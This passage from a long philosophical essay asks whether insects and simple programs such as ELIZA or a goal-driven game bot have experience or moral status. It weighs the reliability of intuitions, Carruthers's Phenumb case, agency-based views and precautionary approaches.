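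Examiners using a standard bedside scale have judged some patients to be unaware because the patients could not show that they were aware. Bedside examination is more careful than intuition, so these errors seem to count against judging a mosquito at a glance. An important difference, though, is that the patients' injuries kept them from acting on what they understood. A healthy mosquito can fly, feed and escape, so if it shows few signs of feeling, paralysis is not the reason.

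The method that revealed the examiners' error also can't be used on insects, because they can't follow a request to imagine playing tennis. Researchers could interpret the woman's scan because they knew how healthy people's brains responded to the same request, and those people could confirm that they were imagining the game. Birch's masking experiments would be the nearest equivalent in bees, but bees couldn't report their experience to confirm the result.

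Birch uses Bainbridge's case to argue that mistakenly denying sentience tends to do more harm than mistakenly attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this depends on how often each mistake occurs and how much the beings suffer, neither of which we know. The harm a mistake would do can affect how cautious we should be, but it is not evidence that a mosquito feels pain.

### ELIZA and later chatbots

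People can also easily err in the other direction, as they did with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, described users' reactions in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and treated it like a person.

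These reactions do not prove that anyone thought ELIZA had experiences. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody thinks a diary feels anything. But if some users thought ELIZA understood and cared about them, they were almost certainly mistaken. Reading the script removes any reason to think it understood them. Still, the secretary's reaction suggests that knowing how a program works may not stop someone from responding to it as a person.

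This correction does not apply to insects, because they have no script that we can read and nobody designed their behaviour to resemble human conversation. But the case does show that people can wrongly attribute experience as well as wrongly deny it.

A newborn and an unresponsive patient would both fail Descartes's language test, while a modern chatbot would pass easily. Descartes believed that every human has a soul, so he would not have applied the test this way. But people who judge by conversation alone are likely to overestimate experience in machines that talk and underestimate it in creatures that cannot.

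We cannot yet call it an error to attribute experience to today's chatbots, because specialists still dispute whether they have any. When Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and the US public in 2024, most respondents thought it very unlikely that AI systems had experience, but a minority took the possibility seriously. The survey covered AI systems in general rather than people's reactions while chatting with one, and the systems have changed a great deal since. Using their model, Shiller and colleagues also found evidence against experience in the language models of 2024, but it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA.

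### When quick judgements earn trust

We can't get an error rate from these cases, because people remember the denials that turned out to be wrong and don't keep a list of the stones and thermostats they correctly judged to feel nothing. But if people are wrong about mosquitoes, we might never find out. We can instead ask whether people were ever in a position to learn which small creatures have experience.

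The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is the case or what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, because fires behave fairly regularly and a wrong guess soon becomes obvious, but people who forecast political events many years ahead usually do not.

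One of their examples comes from neonatal intensive care, where doctors once argued about whether babies feel pain. Nurses there could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. They could learn from the results which of their hunches were right, but surgeons had no test to check whether a baby had felt an operation.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was known for predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients whose illness he predicted. Muscle relaxants could similarly have reinforced the belief that newborns felt nothing, because a surgeon who gave one to a baby would see the baby lie still.

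Nobody gets feedback on whether a mosquito feels anything. Someone who swats one learns only whether they hit it. Over decades of practice, an entomologist can become excellent at predicting what a wasp will do next, because the wasp's behavior soon shows whether each prediction was right. This skill need not extend to judging whether the wasp feels anything. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can be very confident in intuitions they have had no chance to learn, so seeming obvious does not make up for the lack of feedback.

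In *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), the philosopher Robert Cummins similarly demanded that philosophers' intuitions be *calibrated*, or checked against an independent source. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, critics could suspect that his telescope had created them. He could answer by pointing it at distant objects on Earth and letting people compare the image with what they saw up close. Cummins argued that philosophers can calibrate their intuitions only if they have another way to find the answer, and that they would then no longer need the intuitions.

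His last step is too quick. Once Galileo had checked his telescope on Earth, he could use it on the Moon, which nobody could visit. We might check our judgements about experience on people and then apply them to insects, but we would have less reason to trust the results. Galileo had good reason to think that his lenses worked the same way whatever he pointed them at, whereas our judgements about people rely on speech, facial expressions and familiar gestures, which insects lack. Our reaction to an insect may depend on disgust or on how fast it moves, and checking our judgements about people would not show whether those cues are reliable.

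### Other human minds

Some philosophers reply that the demand for calibration would also force us to stop believing that other people have minds. Nobody has ever checked another person's experience from the inside. When someone says that a burn hurts, their report is evidence of pain only if we already assume that their words express a feeling.

This is a good objection to a strict version of the demand. We know that other people feel pain, so we must be able to know some things about experience without a fully independent check. But the intuition about mosquitoes may be less trustworthy, because other people resemble us so closely that the argument from analogy gives us strong grounds for believing in their minds, even without any immediate impression of them.

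We also get partial feedback on our judgements about people. An anaesthetist may judge that a patient is unconscious and find out the next day that the patient can repeat what the surgeons said. Kate Bainbridge's doctors learned of their mistake from her. Anyone who accepts that people's reports usually express their experiences can use those reports to correct particular judgements, though a sceptic could answer that a being without experience might store and repeat the same information. We have no comparable evidence for correcting our judgements about insects.

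Some philosophers hold that we may trust how things seem, without calibrating our intuitions first, until we find a reason for doubt. On this view, if a mosquito seems to someone to feel nothing, that person starts with some justification for believing it. But we have reasons to doubt this intuition: speed and unlikeness to humans affect how much of a mind people see in something, disgust may also affect it, and many people do not share the intuition. Belief in other human minds faces no comparable reasons for doubt, so we can keep it while giving much less weight to the intuition about mosquitoes.

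### How much the intuition should change our minds

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the intuition's reliability. Suppose someone gives insects a 30% chance of having experience before consulting the intuition, and that small creatures without experience strike people as feeling nothing in 90% of cases. We then need to know how often creatures that do have experience also strike people as feeling nothing.

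In 1,000 such cases, 300 would have experience and 700 would not. The intuition of absence would arise in 630 of the 700. If it also arose in 60% of the cases with experience, that would add 180, making 810 in all. Only 180 of these 810 have experience, so the intuition lowers the probability of experience from 30% to about 22%. The table shows this result alongside two other possibilities. It also shows what someone should conclude if they consult their intuitions and do *not* find that insects seem to feel nothing.

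| How often the intuition arises when experience is present | Likelihood ratio in favour of absence | Probability of experience for someone who has the intuition | Probability for someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 1.5 | about 22% | about 63% |
| 10% | 9 | about 4.5% | about 79% |

In the first row, the intuition is equally common whether or not experience is present, so it isn't evidence either way. It comes close to justifying the claim that insects feel nothing only in the last row, which requires people to recognise experience in nine out of ten of the small creatures that have it.

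Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If people react mainly to speed, disgust or an unfamiliar body, the first row is about right, because a fly would look the same to them whether or not it felt anything. If they also react to how simple an insect's behaviour is, and simple behaviour is less common among creatures with experience, something like the second row is more reasonable. It is hard to see how people could have acquired the ability that the last row requires.

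The last column shows a further difficulty for anyone who trusts the intuition. If the intuition is reliable enough to lower one person's probability that insects have experience from 30% to 4.5%, its absence should raise another person's from 30% to 79%. Many people do not find it obvious that bees or ants feel nothing. A defender who treats the intuition as strong evidence must treat their reactions as strong evidence too, or explain why they are worse judges.

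The starting figure of 30% is as arbitrary as the others. Muehlhauser thinks insects are unlikely to be conscious but calls his probabilities "made-up". Someone who started with his 10% for the fruit fly and applied the ratio of 1.5 would get about 7%. But he consulted his intuitions to reach the 10%, so lowering it because insects seem to feel nothing would count the same evidence twice.

### Many people with the same intuition

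Even if one person's intuition that an insect has no experience is weak evidence, the intuitions of thousands would be strong evidence if they were independent. Independence here means that once we know whether an insect has experience, learning one person's reaction doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose ten people all have the intuition, and each one's reaction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of no experience. If the reactions were independent, we would multiply the ratios to get about 58, and the probability of experience would fall from 30% to less than 1%.

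But people who look at a mosquito see the same small, fast-moving body. If that sight causes the intuition in all ten people, we can predict the other nine reactions from the first. Those nine therefore add no evidence, and the probability stays at 22%.

Real cases probably fall in between, because people differ in what they know about insects and how they feel about them. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from people who drew on different information, such as children, beekeepers and neuroscientists, or people from cultures that teach different things about animals. But the surveys found no such agreement about insects, even among people who study animals for a living.

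## From lack of experience to lack of moral status

Suppose the intuition is right, and insects and simple programs feel nothing. To conclude that we can't wrong a mosquito by swatting it, we must also assume that a being needs experience to have moral status. Evidence about insects can't settle whether that assumption is true, because it is a question about ethics.

### Why experience might be necessary

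It may be wrong to slash a painting, but only for the sake of the people who care about it, because nothing can be good or bad for the painting itself. The philosopher Jeff Sebo uses this contrast to explain moral status in *Moral Circle Explosion*, where he describes *sentientism* as the view that moral status is based on sentience. Sentientists usually argue that things can be good or bad for a being only if it has a point of view from which they are good or bad. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, lists Peter Singer, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum among the philosophers who think moral status requires experience, though these three disagree about much else in ethics.

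Muehlhauser supports the view with the example of hurting his ankle during a game and not noticing for five seconds. He suspects that a video would show him already favouring the ankle before he felt any pain. He cares about the pain that followed, but doubts he cares about whatever his nervous system registered beforehand. For the same reason, he doubts he would care about an unconscious fish.

A being could also have experiences without any of them feeling good or bad. Lamey (2016), in *Subjective experience and moral standing*, points out that Klein and Barron argue only that insects have some experience, not that they have pleasure or pain. He thinks insects with experience but no pleasure or pain would raise a question that ethicists have yet to answer. Muehlhauser imagines being aware of his sensations and goals but emotionally indifferent to all of them, and guesses that such an existence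 would have no moral value. If he is right, insects might lack moral status even if Klein and Barron's argument succeeds.

Some philosophers reject sentientism because they think every living thing has moral status. They argue that consciousness is just one of the tools evolution has produced for meeting an organism's needs, and ask why it should matter more than the tools plants have. But plants do not seem to want anything. Sentientism faces a harder challenge from creatures that want things but feel nothing when they fail to get them.

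### Phenumb

In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers argues that the most basic way to harm a being is to frustrate its desires, and that the harm does not depend on how the frustration feels. He begins with people who have taken certain kinds of morphine, who say that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. Pain signals travel along a fast route to the cortex, which lets us locate the pain and gives it its particular feel, and along an older, slower route, which makes us want it to stop. Some types of morphine suppress only the slower route. Carruthers concludes that pain is bad for us because we don't want it, and that it does no harm to a masochist who welcomes it for its own sake.

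Someone's desire can also be frustrated without their knowing it. Carruthers imagines a woman who pays for a public statue of her late husband, then leaves Earth for good on a rocket with no radio. Months later, lightning destroys the statue. He thinks this does not harm her, because she will never know. On his account, frustration harms a being only if it believes it has not got what it wants. Even a simple animal could meet this condition without having thoughts about its own mind, if it wants to eat and is aware that it is not eating.

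Carruthers invents a man called Phenumb to test whether the feeling of frustration matters too. Phenumb talks, makes plans and knows what he wants, but he feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no disappointment when he fails. After a failure, he still says that the goal was worth pursuing and that he has lost something valuable. Carruthers finds it obvious that we should sympathise with Phenumb when a project fails, and that we have some reason to help if he asks.

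Phenumb is still a conscious person who sees and hears as we do, and even his pains can have their usual feel. To extend the argument from him to an animal with no experience at all, Carruthers has to show that Phenumb's awareness of his own desires makes no difference. He points out that Phenumb's desire is frustrated, not his belief that he has it. He also considers Mary, who craves a cigarette but wishes not to give in. We can sympathise with her unsatisfied craving even though she doesn't want to satisfy it. So he thinks the frustration of a simple desire can deserve sympathy whether or not the creature has any attitude towards that desire.

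Mary's case does not fully support this step, because her craving feels unpleasant. Carruthers thinks he can ignore the unpleasantness because Phenumb's case has already shown that feelings are not what matters. The argument about animals therefore depends heavily on our reaction to Phenumb, and we may sympathise with him partly because he is a conscious person who can tell us what he values. An insect with no experience would not be conscious and could not tell us what it values.

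Muehlhauser at first shared Carruthers's reaction, but after reflection he leans towards thinking that Phenumb's conscious life gives him no moral status if none of his experiences feel good or bad. But Carruthers allows Phenumb to have pains that feel as ours do. If those pains are unpleasant, Muehlhauser could agree that Phenumb has moral status and still deny that his failed projects harm him.

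Muehlhauser compares Phenumb with real patients who have auto-activation deficit, a condition that removes almost all emotion and motivation. One patient spent many days doing nothing without getting bored. Some of these patients can play games if someone prompts them, so Muehlhauser imagines one called Joan, who used to love chess. When her opponent takes her queen, she can explain that this makes winning harder, but she feels no disappointment. He thinks nothing bad has happened to her. He then supposes that neither pain nor pleasure moves her and that she can never recover. Part of him still wants to say that winning is good for her, but he is not sure he should trust this impulse.

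Joan's case is less helpful than it looks, because she may hardly want to win. She is playing because someone suggested it, and her condition takes away motivation as well as feeling. Losing a queen would do little harm even to an ordinary player who had agreed to a game out of politeness. Phenumb, by contrast, struggles for his goals and asks for help. So we could agree with Muehlhauser about Joan and with Carruthers about Phenumb.

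Carruthers thinks that people may fail to sympathise with unfelt frustration only because they cannot imagine it. But the same limit could explain why people do sympathise with Phenumb. When they picture his failure, they may imagine him disappointed, even though they know he feels no disappointment. This gives us a reason to distrust both reactions.

### Levy's case for unfelt states

In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) accepts that people can reasonably doubt that insects have experience, even after seeing the evidence. He suggests that we stop treating experience as necessary for moral standing, because mental states that may be unfelt can provide much of the basis for it, and there is less room to doubt that insects have those states.

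The last point is true, as the research on bees suggests, but the fact that such states are easier to investigate does not show that they matter morally. Levy needs a separate argument that unfelt states matter.

Levy argues in *Consciousness Ain't All That* (2024) that many accounts on which experience grounds moral status assume what they set out to prove, and that they fail to explain why some beings seem to have a higher moral status than others. If a human matters more than a mouse, the reason can't just be that the human has experience, because the mouse has it too. Levy proposes that we take seriously the view that moral status depends on functional properties, meaning what a being's mind can do. Experience might then be enough for some moral value without being necessary, and it might add fairly little.

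A sentientist can reply that the human's experiences are richer, or that the human has more to lose. Even if abilities explain why humans matter more than mice, a being might still need experience to matter at all. Birch (2022) takes the more moderate position that interests deserve higher priority when a being consciously experiences their satisfaction or frustration than when a similar being does not. On this view, an unconscious insect could still have some claim on us, but a weaker one than a conscious insect would have.

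### Carruthers's challenge

Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), applied his account of harm to insects and spiders. He argued from their navigation that bees and jumping spiders have beliefs and desires, and concluded that anyone who accepts the following four claims is in difficulty:

1. When people suffer, we should sympathise mainly because their desires are frustrated.
2. Insects and spiders also have desires that can be frustrated.
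3. Their suffering makes no direct moral claim on us.
4. The suffering of some "higher" animals, such as dogs, cats, horses and primates, does make a direct claim on us.

If a dog's frustrated desires give it a moral claim on us, it is hard to see why a bee's should not. Carruthers thinks nobody can reconcile all four claims.

He accepts the first two claims and is certain of the third. In his view, we do nothing wrong if we ignore an insect's suffering, and to think otherwise would be "a serious moral perversion". He agrees that a boy who pulls the legs off ants for fun behaves badly, but he thinks this is because the boy believes he is making them suffer, and because enjoying it will give him a bad character. The wrong would be much the same if the ants felt nothing and wanted nothing.

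Carruthers supports the third claim by distinguishing sympathy that is possible from sympathy that morality requires. A man who finds his family's murderer sinking in quicksand could sympathise with the murderer, but nobody could blame him for not doing so. Carruthers acknowledges that an ant, unlike the murderer, has done nothing to forfeit our sympathy, but replies that being an invertebrate might itself be enough to cancel the requirement. This reply shows that a moral theory could exclude insects, but it doesn't explain why a theory should exclude them.

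He looks to *contractualism* for a reason. The version he describes gives central importance to rational agents, who can reflect on general rules of conduct. Bees can't do this, so on this view their frustrations need not concern us. Babies and some adults can't do it either, but he argues that a moral system would be unstable if it did not give every human the same basic standing. Contractualism still leaves out dogs as well as bees, and his solution is to give up the fourth claim or keep only a much weaker version of it.

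Most people will find this conclusion hard to accept. Someone who kicks a dog seems to wrong the dog, not just to damage their own character. A sentientist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first claim and holding that what matters is how frustration and pain feel. On that view, dogs have moral status because they feel, and bees lack it if they don't. Carruthers could not accept this solution, because he thought that dogs lacked experience too. But for the many people who think that dogs feel and bees don't, his challenge is only as strong as his argument that feeling is not what matters.

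He may also have less reason to be certain of the third claim than he thinks. He believes most people deny that insects have minds at all, and asks whether this is their only reason for thinking that insects have no claim on them. If it is, people who come to accept that insects have beliefs and desires should reconsider that conclusion, and can no longer defend it as obvious.

In *Consider the agent in the arthropod*, Delon, Cook and colleagues (2020) accept that insects can be agents, but reject the third claim. They define agency as a capacity for flexible action based on representations of possible goals. An air bubble rises because physical forces push it up, whereas a honeybee can choose between ways of reaching a goal and learn from the result. They argue that things can matter to a being as an agent even if it feels nothing about them, and that this is enough for moral status. Philosophers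 usually treat sentience as the basis of moral status and agency as something that may enhance it. Delon and colleagues suggest that agency could be the basis, and sentience something that enhances it.

They show that this view is coherent and has serious defenders, such as the philosopher Shelly Kagan. But Carruthers could accept everything they report about insects and still ask why simple agency should be enough for moral status, since he thinks morality is mainly about rational agents. A sentientist could ask what it means for something to matter to a bee that never feels anything. One possible answer is that the bee keeps trying to get it, but programs can also keep trying to get things.

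### A game bot with goals

Muehlhauser puts this problem to Carruthers using the Hero from his puzzle game. He suggests programming the Hero with a belief-desire-intention architecture, a common design in which a program keeps separate records of its information, its goals and its current plans. The Hero's goal is to reach the exit. When a wall or an enemy blocks him, the program records that he has not reached it. Muehlhauser guesses that Carruthers would say this doesn't harm the Hero, but wants to know why.

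Carruthers holds that a believer must have distinct beliefs and desires, made up of parts, which combine to produce plans because of what those parts represent. Behaviour that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires is not enough. We can describe a thermostat that way, but on his view it has no separate states that represent how warm the room is and how warm it should be. The Worm in Muehlhauser's game probably fails this test, since it only compares two positions and moves closer. The improved Hero could easily pass, because his record of where a key is could help him fetch the key or avoid that part of the level, depending on his goal.

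The Hero also seems to meet Delon and colleagues' definition of agency, because he represents a goal and searches for different ways to reach it. They mention further features of insects, such as learning from outcomes and representing their own bodies, but a programmer could add simple versions of these. Delon and colleagues could insist that only living organisms count, but they would then have to explain why being alive matters if feeling does not.

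The enemy in the shooting game also makes and carries out plans. If this kind of agency is enough for moral status, a player who keeps escaping from him may be wronging him, or at least frustrating him in a way that matters morally. Tomasik would accept that such characters matter a tiny amount. Anyone who finds this unbelievable must either deny that agency is enough for moral status or say what agency requires beyond making and carrying out plans.

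Mogensen takes the second course in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*. He argues that satisfying a desire can be good for a being without the capacity for consciousness, but only under far more restrictive conditions than a simple argument from desire suggests. He also thinks there are good grounds for giving moral standing to unconscious beings that have emotions and sentiments. This could exclude the Hero, whose code contains a goal but nothing much like an emotion. Whether it would include bees depends on whether their optimism after a drop of sugar is an emotion in the relevant sense.

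The bot is useful to sentientists because its code gives us good reason to think that it feels nothing. If it also has goals and still seems to have no moral claim on us, lack of feeling is a natural explanation, though it may not be the only one. Most bots have one or two goals, which a programmer can change by editing a line without affecting the rest of the program. Carruthers measures how important a desire is by what the agent would give up for it, and this measure is of little use for a program with only one desire. A defender of agency could say that bots have goals but care about nothing, because caring requires a more complicated set of desires. The defender would then have to show that a mosquito's desires are complicated enough.

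### If the intuition is wrong

If insects do have experience, their numbers could make them extremely important. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two premises that many people might accept separately. One is that we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for good and bad experiences. The other is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. If each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects had a millionth of a human's capacity, together they would deserve as much concern as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number of people alive.

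This calculation also assumes that we can add up small claims until they outweigh large ones. If we can, it is hard to avoid the result by choosing a smaller fraction:

| Weight of each insect, compared with a human | Total for 10¹⁹ insects, in humans | Compared with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 10 trillion | 1,250 times as much |
| One billionth | 10 billion | 1.25 times as much |
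| One trillionth | 10 million | One 800th as much |

The last row uses roughly the figure that Hofstadter flippantly gave for a mosquito's soul. Even at that figure, all insects together would count for as much as the population of a very large city.

Someone who uses this method also can't dismiss insects by saying that insects probably feel nothing, because they would have to be almost certain of it. If we multiply the total in the first row by a 10% chance that insects have experience, the result is still more than a hundred times the human total. At a chance of one in a thousand, the two are about equal.

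Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe two responses without choosing between them. We could accept the conclusion and make insect welfare perhaps our highest ethical priority, or we could decide that the conclusion is absurd and that at least one premise must therefore be false. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a human, the colony counts for as much as ten people, so the premises imply that you should let your neighbour die.

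People can reject this without relying on the intuition that ants feel nothing. They may think that ants feel something and still be sure that they should save the neighbour. Their intuition is then about the priority of humans, and even if it is correct, it is not evidence about what ants feel.

The absurdity of this conclusion counts against the moral premises, or against adding up tiny claims, rather than against the claim about insects. If we are certain that we should save the neighbour and that concern should be proportional to capacity, it follows that ants have less capacity than the premise says. But this inference depends on how many ants there are, and whether an ant has experience can't depend on that. If only a thousand ants had ever existed, their total claim would be a thousandth of a human's, nothing absurd would follow, and we would have no such reason to deny that they feel.

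Philosophers have proposed changes to the moral premises. Sebo contrasts Singer, who thinks equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them, with Kagan, who thinks interests count for more in beings with greater sentience or agency. For Singer, we may save an elephant before a mouse because the elephant can suffer more. Kagan would add that the same amount of suffering matters more in the elephant. On such a view, an insect with a millionth of our capacity to suffer could also have a much lower status, and the two reductions would multiply. If its status were also a millionth of ours, the result would match the last row of the table.

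The two intuitions may still be hard to separate in practice. Saving the ants may seem absurd partly because we can't take their suffering seriously. We can check this by replacing the ants with animals that we are confident can suffer. Someone who would save one human rather than any number of mice is relying on human priority. Someone who would save ten million mice, but not ten million ants with the same total capacity, probably doubts that the ants feel anything. DeGrazia (2020), in *On the possibility of invertebrate sentience*, warns against assuming that it would be absurd for some invertebrates to have moral status. That assumption is much harder to defend than human priority. We can grant that an ant matters a little without agreeing that ten million of them matter more than our neighbour.

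The view that humans have moral priority needs a defence too. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people often base it on our sophisticated minds. Future AI systems might have more sophisticated minds than ours, and would then have priority over us for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to suppose that humans have just passed the highest threshold that matters.

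### Acting under doubt

We have to decide how to treat insects without knowing whether they feel or whether feeling is necessary for moral status. Sebo argues that both kinds of uncertainty should affect what we do. If we are only 90% sure that killing someone is permissible, it seems reckless to go ahead as though we were certain.

Doubt about whether insects lack experience and doubt about whether moral status requires it both raise the chance that insects have moral status. Suppose someone thinks experience is enough for moral status and gives insects a 10% chance of having it. They also think there is a 20% chance that desires like an insect's are enough without experience. If the two are independent, the chance that insects have moral status is 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. So a person could be quite confident that insects feel nothing but much less confident that they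 lack moral status. By the same reasoning, the improved Hero would have a chance of nearly 20%, unless his goals fall short of an insect's desires. Someone who finds that figure far too high should probably lower the 20% estimate or explain how insects differ from Hero.

Sebo proposes giving some consideration to every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, and more to those more likely to matter. He is very unsure about insects, but thinks the stakes are high because people kill trillions of them a year on farms and quadrillions with insecticides. His proposal does not specify how much consideration a being should get. A *precautionary* approach would treat any being that might be sentient as if it were. An *expected value* approach would multiply the chance that it is sentient by how much it would experience if it were, so a 10% chance of sentience would count for a tenth as much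 as certainty.

Sebo recognises that we can also be too inclusive, since treating objects as though they had feelings may lead us to neglect beings that really do. He thinks this is usually the lesser mistake, but it is a reason to set a threshold below which a chance is negligible. An avatar in a video game plausibly falls below it. Sebo says we might be confident that current artificial beings feel nothing, though he asks whether we can be certain. For insects, an intuition that lowers the probability of experience from 30% to 22% still leaves it far above any sensible threshold.

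Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* relies less on probabilities. It starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which Birch thinks every reasonable ethical view accepts. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible, or if people have not taken proportionate precautions against it. If there is serious evidence that an animal might be sentient, as he thinks there is for adult insects, it is reckless or negligent to put the animal at risk without considering proportionate precautions. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to hear from experts and then decide which precautions are proportionate. They would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than necessary, and is consistent with how we treat similar risks.

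Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution alone does not determine which harms we should try hardest to avoid. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, we should restrict fishing as soon as there is suggestive evidence that they feel pain, but if we most want to avoid harming or restricting the people who catch and eat fish, we should allow fishing until the evidence is strong. They find the second kind of caution in John Stuart Mill, who thought that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. If speculative harms were enough to justify restrictions, almost any freedom would be at risk.

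Birch can reply that he asks only for proportionate precautions, but he leaves the panels to decide what is proportionate, and panels of humans will probably favour humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that if a panel represented species by their expected sentience, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every one that humans had, even if each insect had only a 10% chance of having a millionth of our sentience. Such a panel might consider it proportionate to demolish London to save the insects that die there. If we think this would be disproportionate, we are again relying on human priority, which Birch's principles do not justify.

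The objection matters most where protecting insects would require large sacrifices from people, for example if farmers had to give up insecticides and lost much of their crop. In other cases, the two kinds of caution hardly conflict. A researcher who anaesthetises ants before cutting off their legs gives up very little, and so does a farmer who switches to an equally cheap but quicker way of killing crickets. Someone who thinks that insects probably feel nothing, and that humans should come first, could still support both precautions.
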